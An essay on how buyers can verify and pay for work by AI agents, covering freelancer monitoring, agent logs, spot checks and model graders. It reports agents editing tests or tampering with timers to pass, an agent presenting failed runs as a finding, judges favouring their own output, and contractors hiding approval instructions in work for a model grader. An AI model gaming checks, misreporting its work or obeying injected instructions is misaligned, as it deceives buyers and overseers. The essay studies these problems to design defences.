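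Upwork guarantees payment only for hours that meet its rules. *How Hourly Payment Protection works for freelancers* requires screenshots that relate to the job, notes that describe the work, "adequate and fair" activity and a total within the weekly limit. It excludes idle time and hours the contractor entered manually. For each client, the guarantee has a lifetime cap of $2,500 or 50 hours at the contractor's average rate, whichever is lower.

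If the buyer disputes some hours, Upwork checks whether the diary meets these rules, and its decision is final. It does not consider complaints about quality, so a buyer who receives forty well-documented hours of poor work has no claim under the hourly rules.

The diary would still help the owner of the web shop because it could show whether the reviewer ever opened the payment code, which the finished report could not. But activity is a poor measure of careful reading. A freelancer who posted on Upwork's forum as Tatyana M (2022) quoted a message from the company that classed any time slot with 40 percent activity or less as low. A reviewer could clear that threshold by retyping the output of a free scanner, but would fall below it while spending ten minutes thinking about one difficult function.

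### What monitoring did to one market

The best evidence on work logs comes from the platform Freelancer, which in August 2015 improved its tracking feature, available for hourly projects but not fixed-price ones. Liang, Hong and Gu (2025), in *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms*, compared how the two kinds of project changed, to cancel out anything that affected the whole platform. Their sample had 3,118 hourly and 9,344 fixed-price projects.

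After the change, hourly projects attracted 27.8 percent more bids, mostly from people without a reputation on the platform. Buyers insisted less on experienced contractors, and labour costs fell by 19.5 percent. Completion rates and ratings did not fall significantly. An earlier version, *Effects of IT-enabled Monitoring Systems in Online Labor Markets* (2016), describes monitoring as a partial substitute for reputation because buyers rely less on a contractor's past when they can watch the current job.

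The study shows that buyers felt safe hiring cheaper and less experienced people. That is good for newcomers, and it matters for agent markets, where nearly every contractor is new. But the study measured quality by completion and ratings, so it cannot show whether the aspects of quality that buyers don't notice held up. Monitoring also doesn't tell buyers who is capable before they hire.

Monitoring also has drawbacks for contractors. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*, start from the observation that workers often dislike being watched and ask for higher wages on monitored jobs. Labour costs can still fall if the extra bidders that monitoring attracts lower wages by more than this dislike raises them. Liang, Hong and colleagues, in *Gender Wage Gap in Online Gig Economy*, found women less willing than men to bid for monitored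 jobs, and estimate that this explains 44 percent of the gender pay gap they observed.

### Who writes an agent's log

A buyer learns nothing about an agent from screenshots and mouse clicks, but an agent's work can leave a far more detailed trail. A full log can contain the text sent to the language model, the model's replies and every call to an outside tool. With a complete log, a buyer can check whether the payment code went into the model at all, while a screenshot shows only that a file was open on a freelancer's screen.

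The difficulty with a work log is who keeps it. Upwork owns its tracker, but an agent's log usually comes from the software that runs the agent, which the contractor's principal controls. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that the party whose conduct is in question then writes the evidence.

Even an honest agent's reports on its own work are unreliable. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes agents that report a successful software release because a server accepted their request, even though acceptance does not prove that the new version is running. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) analysed 526 failed attempts at very long programming tasks and found gaps in how the agent had tested its own work in 524 of them.

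Signatures don't guarantee that a log is complete. Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so later edits are detectable. But if an agent never records an action, the remaining entries still verify. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates integrity, meaning that nobody altered the entries, from completeness, meaning that none is missing. Zhao reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs. A hash chain on the agent software's own log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

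So somebody else has to write at least one of the records. Figuera proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt for the call and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. For the security review, the site that stores the shop's code could certify that the agent had downloaded the payment files. The receipts have gaps, because an agent can work without calling any service, a service can collude with it, and services have little reason to take part. The receipts also go to the agent's owner, which in a marketplace is the contractor's side, and it could withhold the unfavorable ones.

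A buyer can avoid some of these problems by letting the agent reach its code only through a server that the buyer runs. *Proof of Execution* (2026) argues more generally that a log is complete if only one component holds the credentials needed to act, since every action then has to pass through it.

### Proof that it ran

Outside records show which steps an agent took, but not whether its principal has switched it to a cheaper model. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses a notary that helps set up the encrypted connection between an agent and a model provider. Without reading a reply, the notary can certify that it came from the named service. The first message took 15 to 80 percent longer than an ordinary call. By the 32nd, each message took about two to seven times as long as an ordinary call, because the notary has to handle a growing conversation. The certificate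 does not stop the principal from running a job several times and showing only the best-looking run, or from presenting an old reply as new.

Another method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware signs a statement of which program ran there. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one to prove that an agent had passed its answers through a published safety filter. Their checks detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the answer or the signed statement. Responses took 34 percent longer on average, and the machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

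Yet one of the filters caught only 54 percent of unsafe messages, and a malicious developer could study its public code to evade it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety.

The proof is weaker still when a contractor keeps its code private, because the hardware can then show that the code ran correctly but not that it was worth running, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains. One remedy is to have a language model inspect the code inside the sealed environment and publish only its verdict, though the buyer then has to trust that model's judgement. Such hardware is unavailable for most cloud-hosted models, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which suggests rerunning the declared model on the recorded inputs and comparing the results.

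Some designs would still pay on this kind of evidence. *TessPay* (2026) releases escrow on cryptographic evidence that the agent carried out the task. *TessIndex* (2026) adds a receipt for every tool or model call and releases the money once a group of independent verifiers agrees that the execution was valid. A reviewer that ran only a free scanner could supply genuine receipts for every step. It would fail verification only if someone had written a condition that tests the review itself, and that condition would be just as useful without the receipts.

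### Stages or activity?

Payment by stage can also work for AI agents, and should work better for them than for people wherever a program can check the work. When checks take little effort, the buyer can set many small milestones, and a buyer that is itself an AI agent can run the checks without delaying the contractor. The buyer should specify the exact form of each part of the job before work starts, repeat the earlier tests at every milestone, and hold back a substantial share of the price until the whole job has passed.

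Paying for recorded activity works badly for AI agents. Freelancers have to spend the hours they record and can bill at most 24 a day, whereas an agent can make any number of model calls, so paying per call encourages unnecessary ones. The laboratory market described earlier also suggests that buyers gain little from seeing which service they received if they cannot tell which one they needed.

Logs are more useful for deciding whether to pay than for deciding how much. Any careful job includes certain steps. For example, a reviewer who never opened the payment code cannot have reviewed it. Rejecting work that lacks such a step raises the detection rate d and barely changes the false-rejection rate f, provided that the buyer or a third party keeps the record. The gain will shrink once contractors know about the check, because an agent can send every file through the agreed model with a careless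 one-line instruction. The buyer would have to read the instruction to notice, and instructions are often what the contractor's principal most wants to keep secret.

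## Spot checks, known-answer questions and repeated work

A buyer who orders thousands of tiny jobs cannot read every log or delivery, because the reading would cost more than the work. Buyers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did such jobs for pay, faced this problem from 2005 until Amazon closed the site on 30 September 2026. Most tasks, such as copying prices from a receipt, paid less than 50 cents. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported that Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure, which came as AI systems took over some of this simple work. The buyers' ways of checking work may still be useful, since anyone who orders in bulk from AI agents has the same problem.

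### Checking without reading

Buyers on Mechanical Turk approved or rejected each piece of work, and workers earned nothing for rejected work. Silberman and Irani (2016), in *Operating an Employer Reputation System*, explain that buyers could leave the decision to software. If a buyer did nothing, the work counted as approved, as on Upwork. The platform then paid the worker after 30 days at most, and some regular buyers shortened this to a day or two.

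Software can judge work by mixing in questions whose answers the buyer already knows. In the experiments behind *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011), ten of the 50 comparisons in each task were ones on which users agreed overwhelmingly. Early runs had produced many answers that looked random, most of them from a few people. The known answers helped identify these people and significantly reduced cheating, although the researchers also limited how much one person could do in a day and admitted only workers with good records.

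Ten known-answer questions are enough to separate careful workers from guessers. Suppose each has two possible answers, a careful worker gets 95 percent right, a guesser gets half right, and the buyer rejects anyone with fewer than eight correct. A guesser passes about 5 percent of the time and a careful worker 99 percent, so the detection rate d is about 0.95 and the false-rejection rate f about 0.01. With five questions and a pass mark of four, a guesser passes 19 percent of the time. Workers don't know which questions are checked, so ten known answers put the pay for all 50 at risk, but the buyer spends a fifth of the budget on answers it already has.

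When nobody knows the answers, the buyer can give the same task to several workers. Silberman and Irani describe a common version in which software pays two workers if they agree. If they don't, it asks a third and pays only the two in the majority. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, calculated that for a task in which workers copied items from receipts, this would raise accuracy from 89 to 96.6 percent and the cost per item from 3 cents to about 7. They did not test this experimentally, and the calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

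Buyers could also keep careless workers out by setting a minimum approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that buyers accepted. Many researchers set it at 95 percent.

### What the checks achieved

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) compares known-answer questions with other ways of improving work. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each showing one to 14 people. The score measures how closely their boxes matched the correct ones, from zero for a missed face to 100 for a perfect match.

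| Design | Average score |
|---|---|
| Flat pay, no checks | 73.7 |
| Some photographs with known answers, and immediate feedback on them | 75.5 |
| Photograph split into small jobs, with workers finding the faces first | 71.7 |
| Photograph split into small jobs, with the faces already marked | 67.5 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low basic pay, with a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
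| Several workers in turn, each adding to the last one's boxes | 55.6 |

Only the known-answer questions beat the version without checks, and only by 1.8 points. A design that tested workers at the start and during the job, then followed up with warnings and bonuses, scored 7.5 percent above the version without checks. These workers had already passed an entry test, and the researchers removed only three obvious spammers in the study, so there was little cheating left to deter. Part of the gain probably came from honest workers learning from the feedback what the buyer wanted. Amazon employed all the researchers at the time of the study.

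Warning workers that sloppy work could cost them their pay can also improve accuracy. It did in one of the studies in *Enhancing Big Data in the Social Sciences with Crowdsourcing* (2016), where workers answered yes-or-no questions about mental health websites. But accuracy in one version of the task was only 63 percent, not much better than chance. Time spent correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.34), which is another reason to be wary of paying for recorded activity.

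Known answers also wear out. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers recognise them when a buyer draws repeatedly on a small pool.

*Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that the approval rate had stopped working as a filter by 2022. Researchers who used CloudResearch, a company that helps them run studies, rejected only 0.5 percent of 40 million submissions, and 49 percent of these researchers had never rejected any. Studies of data quality typically find that 8 to 12 percent of responses are poor, so careless workers had excellent approval rates.

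Hauser and colleagues asked about 300 people who met the usual 95 percent requirement how much they would pay for a soda, and 19 percent said more than $20, compared with 3 percent of workers whom CloudResearch itself had vetted. Five of the six researchers worked for CloudResearch, which sells access to the vetted group, but the rejection figures alone are enough to explain the filter's failure.

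### Rejection and Turkopticon

Academic researchers rejected too little work, while some other buyers rejected good work. Mechanical Turk required buyers to give a reason for a rejection, but Silberman and Irani report that the single letter "X" was enough. The platform's *Participation Agreement* forbade rejection "without good cause", but it also excluded disputes from Amazon's responsibility and made the buyer the owner of the work as soon as the worker had done it. A buyer could therefore reject work without paying for it and still use it.

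In 2008 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman asked workers what a workers' bill of rights should include. Of the 67 who replied, 35 felt that buyers regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily (*Turkopticon*, 2013). Complaining seldom helped. One large buyer said that reading a worker's email "costs more than what you paid them". The head of another firm treated complaints as a sign that the checking software might need changes, but rarely reversed the software's decisions.

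Irani and Silberman responded with Turkopticon, a website and browser extension on which workers rated buyers for pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication. By early 2016, users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 buyers.

Benson and colleagues tested whether these ratings were accurate. One research assistant picked tasks from buyers with good, bad or no ratings, and another did the work diligently without knowing the buyers' ratings. Well-rated buyers rejected 1.4 percent of the work, unrated buyers 4.3 percent and badly rated buyers 7.5 percent. These figures come close to measuring f directly, although they rest on only about 600 tasks and the second assistant may have made some mistakes. That assistant also earned about 40 percent more per hour from well-rated buyers, mostly because their tasks took less time.

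Bad ratings also slow a buyer's hiring. Benson and colleagues set up 36 buyer accounts and gave some good or bad reviews. The well-rated accounts attracted workers about twice as fast as the badly rated ones, and the quality of the work was the same. Badly rated accounts still found workers because only about half the workers used Turkopticon.

Turkopticon could warn workers about a buyer but could not overturn a rejection. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025), a later history of the project, describes "mass rejections", in which a buyer rejects a whole batch at once. In 2022 one company rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks because of an error in its own code. Amazon admitted the mistake six months later but did not compensate the workers. Rejections also lowered workers' approval rates, which could shut them out of other jobs. More than a thousand workers signed a petition to limit how many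 rejections from one buyer could count against a worker, but Amazon did not adopt the limit. *Taking A HIT* (2016) had suggested returning rejected work for repair, which would give the buyer a usable result and the worker a second chance.

Both failures made the approval rate a less reliable measure of workers. If buyers accept everything, d is close to zero and careless workers look good. If buyers reject work because their software is faulty or to save money, f is high and careful workers look bad.

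### Checking a random share

A buyer can also save money by checking only some deliveries. Suppose it picks a share a of them at random and accepts the rest unseen. A careless contractor then loses the stake with probability ad, and a careful one with probability af, so careful work pays if

**a(d − f)(P + S + R) ≥ c**

As before, P is the price, S the deposit, R the future earnings at risk and c the extra cost of working carefully.

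Suppose a firm orders many security reviews at $100 each, and careful work costs the contractor an extra $30. In some orders, a developer first plants a flaw that free scanners miss, and the firm refuses any report that does not mention it. If a careful reviewer finds the flaw 95% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time, then careless work fails the check with probability d = 0.9 and careful work with probability f = 0.05. With no deposit and no future earnings at risk, the share of orders with a planted flaw, a, must be at least 30/(0.85 × 100), or about 0.35. A $200 deposit lowers this minimum to 30/(0.85 × 300), or about 0.12. If each planted flaw costs the firm $60 in developer time, the deposit cuts the cost of checking from about $21 per order to $7.

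The larger stake costs careful contractors no more on average. Without a deposit, they lose $100 to a false rejection about once in 57 jobs. With a deposit, they lose $300 about once in 170 jobs. Both average about $1.76 per job. A small contractor may still dislike the rarer, bigger loss, and has to find the money for the $200 deposit up front.

The calculation assumes that the contractor cannot predict which orders the buyer will check. If the contractor can tell checks from real orders, it can treat them differently, and the buyer then learns little from the checks about the rest of its work.

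### Repeating work with agents

Having a second person repeat a job costs as much as hiring the first, but a buyer using AI agents can have the same job done three times for the price of some extra computing and compare the results. This is most useful when the answers are short enough for a program to match, such as the items on a receipt.

Two security reports will not match word for word, but their overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one agent finds three flaws, another also finds three, and only one flaw is on both lists. The second agent found one of the first agent's three, which suggests that it finds about a third of all flaws. If its three flaws are a third of the total, there are about nine. The two reports contain five of them, so about four are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch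 and counting the marked ones in a second catch. With numbers this small the estimate is very rough, but the owner of the web shop at least learns that the search is probably incomplete.

The method fails if the two agents tend to miss the same flaws. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so two copies may list the same three flaws because neither can recognise the other six. The owner would then conclude that there were only three. Majority voting has the same weakness. If all the copies misread the same receipts, accuracy stays at 89 percent however many vote. A later section gives a formula for votes with correlated errors.

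Paying only the contractors in the majority also becomes less fair when contractors make the same errors. Suppose a contractor answers a yes-or-no question correctly and two others answer it too, each with an 11 percent chance of error. If the other two err independently, both are wrong about 1 percent of the time, and the contractor goes unpaid. If they are copies of the same model and always err together, the contractor goes unpaid 11 percent of the time. Contractors would then have a reason to switch to whatever model most others use, which would make the votes even less informative. A buyer could avoid this by choosing contractors that run on different models, but it would need proof of which model each one used.

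### Work that a program can test

Software is easier to check because the buyer can run it. A test suite is a set of small programs that feed inputs to the delivered code and compare the results with the correct ones. Rerunning the suite costs almost nothing, so the buyer can test every delivery (a = 1). The tests catch any error in the behaviour they cover but miss errors elsewhere. They can also fail correct code if they check for a detail that the instructions never mentioned.

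AI agents can also pass tests without doing the work. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions had to fail, so every pass came from a shortcut, such as editing the tests or writing code that recognised the test inputs. GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time on one set of tasks taken from real software projects. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks, probably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

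METR described similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When it asked one of OpenAI's models to make a program run faster, the model tampered with the timer instead. The models METR tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may cheat more or less often, but a buyer usually cannot tell which model a contractor runs.

Code can also pass the tests without any cheating and still be poor, as METR's study of open-source maintainers showed. Tests seldom measure whether other programmers can understand the code or whether it fits the rest of the project.

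Buyers can reduce these problems by giving the contractor some tests and keeping others back for the final decision. The final tests should run on a machine that the contractor cannot reach. But a dishonest buyer can invent a failure on hidden tests, the same danger that Mechanical Turk's workers faced. To prevent this, the escrow contract could require the buyer to deposit a fingerprint of the hidden tests before work starts, and to reveal the tests if it refuses the work. The contractor, or whoever settles the dispute, could then rerun them. Each refusal would use up some tests, since other contractors could read them afterwards.

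### Which work suits cheap checks?

Checks that take little effort also work for agents when a job has many similar parts, such as labels, data entry or short product descriptions. If a contractor botches a fifth of 10,000 descriptions, a random sample of ten has an 89 percent chance of including at least one bad one. The buyer only has to read those ten, but must be able to recognise a bad description.

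These checks carry over best to AI agents where a program can decide whether the work is right. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case. The checker accepts only valid proofs, so the buyer has to judge only whether the contractor proved the right statement. Code with thorough hidden tests comes next. For such work, a buyer can rely on checks more heavily with agents than with people, since an agent can fix a failed delivery and resubmit it within minutes.

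Checks work poorly when the value of a job depends on something rare. If one description in 100 is bad, a sample of ten will include a bad one only about 10 percent of the time, and the buyer would need to read about 230 to have a 90 percent chance of finding one. A security review is an extreme case, because a single missed flaw can make it worthless. Planting flaws in the payment code is worth paying for because it can show whether the reviewer looked there at all, but it cannot show whether the reviewer found the flaws that were already there. Essays, designs and legal advice are even harder to check because they have no known answer, so a buyer who cannot judge them needs an evaluator who can.

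## AI models as judges of delivered work

A language model can read a six-page security report in seconds, for a small fraction of what a second reviewer would charge. An agent buyer will probably use a language model as the judge, or be one itself, whenever the work has no answer key. The model then decides, in place of the web shop's owner, whether the contractor gets paid. How well this works depends on the model's detection rate d and false-rejection rate f, both of which researchers have measured for only a few kinds of work.

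### A market where agents judge each other

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which AI agents order, bid for, carry out, judge and pay for work. The market has 25 agents, five on each of five language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT 5.4 Nano and GLM 4.7 Flash. Each agent has a private skill, such as coding or data science. The work comes from a pool of 234 tasks in three existing benchmarks. Of these, 112 involve querying data with tools, 75 involve writing function calls, and 47 resemble professional work.

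In each round, every agent receives tasks from its principal, which it must post for other agents to do. Those agents send sealed bids, each with a price and a short proposal, and the buyer picks one based on these and the bidder's record. The winner chooses a model to do the task and pays for the computing. The buyer then reads the result, without seeing the benchmark's score for it, and pays anything from half the bid to all of it. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Liu and colleagues ran each version of the market ten times, for 24 rounds each.

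With trade, the surplus per completed task (the value of the work, adjusted for quality, minus the cost of computing) was 1.58 times as high as when the agents did their own tasks. The work also scored better, and wealth was more evenly spread.

The judging was much less impressive. Buyers recognised excellent work and complete failures, but for work that scored between 0 and 0.5 on a scale up to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Of the work that scored at least 0.5, 14 percent earned less than 95 percent of the agreed price. Buyers keep whatever they don't pay, so some of these underpayments may have been deliberate rather than honest mistakes.

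The contract guarantees half the price, so only $50 of a $100 job is at stake, and P = 50 in the condition for careful work, (d − f)(P + S + R) ≥ c. If careful work costs an extra $30 and no deposit or future earnings are at risk, d − f must be at least 0.6, compared with 0.3 if the whole price were at stake. If each underpayment cost the contractor the full $50, so that f = 0.14, buyers would have to catch 74 percent of bad work instead of 44 percent. The weak correlation for middling work suggests that these buyers would struggle to catch that much of the half-finished work a careless contractor delivers. The guarantee does protect honest contractors, who lose at most $50 to a bad judgement.

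Judging also uses computing, so a contract has to reach a minimum size to be worthwhile. Suppose a task is worth 5 cents and costs 1 cent to do, and each contract costs another 20 cents for bidding, selecting, judging and paying. A contract for one task loses 16 cents, one for five tasks breaks even and one for ten earns 20 cents. Liu and colleagues tried all three sizes, found single-task contracts were not viable, and put ten units of similar work in every contract.

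Another rule change let agents see which model family a trading partner belonged to. Trade between families fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved as expected. Instructions to be honest or cooperative did not consistently reduce payment problems. Replacing agents six times as fast lowered both quality and wealth. Agents with a record of paying well ended up richer (correlation 0.44), but this does not prove that paying well made them rich, since richer agents may spend more freely.

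All five models are cheap to run, and the best models of late 2026 might judge better. The money was simulated and a program could score the tasks, so the market gives little indication of how agents would handle a contractor with real money to gain from deceiving them.

### How accurate model graders are

Model graders do best when they only have to compare a delivery with something known. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) tested a model on work close to the web shop's, having it decide whether findings in a security audit matched known vulnerabilities. The model agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings and rejected the other two, which the researchers had accepted. Across the full evaluation, the researchers identified only one finding that the model had wrongly accepted. An agent could use such a grader for the planted flaws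 described earlier, because the grader would only have to decide whether the report mentions the flaw.

Professional work without an answer key is harder to judge. *BenGER* (2026) compared a model judge with human reviewers on written solutions to German legal problems. Averaged over all solutions, the judge's score was within 0.01 points of the blind reviewers' average. But on a stricter test of whether a judge can replace a human grader, GPT-5.4-mini passed for human-written solutions and failed for AI-written ones. The correlation between its scores for a correct result and the expert's fell from 0.76 to 0.62 on the AI-written solutions. There were too few reviewers to establish the difference statistically. If it holds, it is a problem for agent markets, where nearly all deliveries are AI-written.

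An AI judge can also match people's average scores and still misjudge single jobs. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, and both people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 gave higher scores for correctness, averaging 1.44 against 1.24. Its agreement with people on individual answers was 0.14, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On whether the answers stuck to the source documents, the two averages nearly matched, at 1.67 and 1.63, but agreement was still only 0.40. Contractors are paid by the job, so an accurate average does not help those whose work the grader misjudges.

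Experts sometimes disagree too. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked people with relevant expertise to choose the better of two AI-written research reports. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58 percent of the time. If every pair had one right answer and the experts erred independently, 58 percent agreement would mean that each expert was right about 70 percent of the time. The test covered only ten pairs, so it does not establish that the model is the better judge, but it does show that a model could match an expert and still often be wrong.

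### From error rates to payment

To find d and f, a study has to report a grader's results on good and bad work separately. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) does this for a model that graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Two of the researchers also rated the answers, using the official answers and the relevant legal texts.

| | Answer correct, according to people | Answer incorrect, according to people |
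|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Model refused | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The model refused 27.1 of the 28 percent of answers that were incorrect, so d = 27.1/28 = 0.97. It refused 10.8 of the 72 percent that were correct, so f = 10.8/72 = 0.15. Many of the correct answers it refused may have been factually consistent but less detailed than it required.

If the price is $100 and careful work costs $30 more than careless work, (0.97 − 0.15) × 100 = 82, far above 30. A stake of $37 would be enough. In the earlier version of the security review, careful work costs the contractor $80 and careless work $50. A careful contractor would be paid 85 percent of the time and earn an average of $5 a job, compared with $20 if always paid, while a careless one would lose about $47. This grader would therefore keep careless contractors out, but careful contractors would lose most of their profit.

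How much a buyer can trust a single decision also depends on what share of the incoming work is good. The table applies the same d and f to 100 deliveries.

| Good deliveries among 100 | Accepted | Share of accepted work that is bad | Refused | Share of refused work that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 77 | 0.4% | 23 | 58% |
| 50 | 44 | 4% | 56 | 13% |
| 16 | 16 | 17% | 84 | 3% |

When most contractors in a market are good, more than half of the grader's refusals are mistakes, so its refusals need a second review. When most are bad, one in six of the deliveries the same grader accepts is bad, so its acceptances need the second review instead.

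These rates come from short answers to legal questions, in which the model's errors were unintentional. But a contractor who is paid according to the verdict, and knows which model will judge the delivery and with what instructions, can write many careless drafts, run the same check on each and submit one that passes. Each bad draft has about a 3 percent chance of passing. If those chances are independent, at least one of ten drafts passes 28 percent of the time, which lowers d from 0.97 to 0.72. With 25 drafts, d is 0.44 and careful work no longer pays. Careful contractors can also check their drafts, which would lower f and raise the number of careless drafts needed to reach that point to about 37, but an agent can produce 37 careless drafts quickly.

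### Favoritism and text written for the grader

Many studies have found that models rate their own output too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and the researchers compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other models' rankings of it. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the others did, even when that answer rarely came first. For seven of the eight judges, the effect remained when the researchers removed the scoring guidelines. Telling the judges who had written each answer made the effect about 8 percent smaller, so hiding the author's name would do little to prevent it.

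The preference may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text and images together. Within the Qwen family, nine of the 12 pairings of different models showed a bias towards the related model. More capable models may not be fairer, either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that, across the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

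*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) disputes how much of this is favoritism. Suppose a model gave a wrong answer and later votes for it over the right one 60 percent of the time. If it also votes for other models' wrong answers 55 percent of the time, it mostly cannot tell right from wrong on that question, and only the extra 5 points are favoritism. In this comparison across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

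Under either explanation, the buyer suffers the same loss because the grader accepts mistakes it would have made itself. The buyer can avoid favoritism by using a grader from another model family, but reducing uncertainty requires one that knows more about the subject.

Contractors can also exploit other biases in model graders. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming a text's author affect the verdict. It also lists influences reported in earlier work, including the order of the answers, their length and tone, and the supposed opinions of other judges. A contractor could pad the security report, write it in a confident tone and add that two other reviewers had approved it. It could also falsely label the grader's own model as the author.

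A contractor can also manipulate the grader more directly, by putting instructions in the delivered work. A language model receives both the work and its grading instructions as text, and may follow instructions in the work as if they were its own. For example, a code comment or white text on a white page could contain an instruction to approve the job. If this trick succeeds with probability w and only careless contractors use it, d falls to d(1 − w) while f stays the same. With the rates from *Beyond Case Law*, careful work stops paying once the trick succeeds more than about 53 percent of the time.

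Filtering out hidden text and comments helps, but a report must contain some prose, and an instruction in that prose can look like a finding. A stronger defence is to have the grader extract specific facts, such as the file and line of each flaw, and have an ordinary program compare them with a list of known flaws. An instruction to approve the work then has much less effect, but the method only works when the buyer has such a list.

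### Who grades benchmarks of freelance work

Researchers who test agents on paid work still rely on people to judge the results. The Remote Labor Index covers 240 real projects from 23 fields of freelancing, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) considered grading by language models infeasible when they introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*. People still judged every delivery in the July 2026 update, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The evaluators compare an agent's files with those of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept them.

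In that update, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, matched the professional on 16.1 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent at launch (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). That success rate is roughly the one in the bottom row of the table above, where one in six accepted deliveries is bad even with an accurate grader.

Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, reports 94.4 percent agreement between evaluators. But high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails. At launch, a program that rejected every delivery would have matched the evaluators' verdicts on the best agent 97.5 percent of the time. Its d and f would both have been 1, so it would have given contractors no reason to work carefully. Anyone who offers a model as an evaluator should therefore publish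 separate error rates for good and bad work.

*UpBench* (2025) uses 322 simpler jobs from Upwork and combines a list of criteria for each job with human feedback. Such lists make judging more consistent, but adding up the points can mislead a buyer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work in October 2026, and the leading models met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that any of these results would have been rejected or sent back if a person had handed it in. A grader that paid in proportion to the points would still have paid an average of $65 of every $100 for this work.

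In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the tested models. This would look like a result to a grader who read only the finished report and did not check the runs. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a similar problem in agents that tried to discover a new training technique. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the improvement reported in a paper by human researchers, and Owen and Bye warn that AI will claim to have done better.

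The November update included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious flaw in an evaluator that a buyer relies on.

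### Who picks the evaluator and who pays it

An accurate grader is no use to the buyer or the contractor if the other party controls it. Under ERC-8183, the draft standard for jobs between agents, the buyer names a single evaluator when creating the job. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* quotes the standard's warning that a malicious evaluator can approve or refuse jobs arbitrarily. The draft recommends reputation systems or deposits for valuable jobs. CryptoSlate concludes that whoever controls evaluation will control the marketplace.

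In the discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, a developer of a related standard described a way to steal the whole price. One person controls both the contractor and the evaluator through two addresses, delivers useless work and approves it. The job is recorded as completed normally, so a reputation system cannot detect the buyer's loss. Requiring two different addresses doesn't prevent this, because a smart contract cannot check whether different people control them. The theft does require the buyer to choose that evaluator, perhaps from a list of apparently independent ones. Conversely, a buyer who serves as evaluator can refuse good work.

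Another developer's answer is to draw evaluators at random from a pool of candidates who have put down deposits. The buyer can no longer appoint itself, and a dishonest contractor succeeds only when an accomplice happens to be drawn. That can still be profitable if worthless work is cheap to produce. Suppose a contractor secretly controls a tenth of the pool and makes useless files for $1 each. If each job pays $100 and every other evaluator rejects the files, the contractor is still paid one time in ten and earns an average of $9 a job. The threat of losing the deposit helps only if somebody notices the false approval. A further proposal would let outside services use evidence such as shared funding to estimate whether two addresses are independent.

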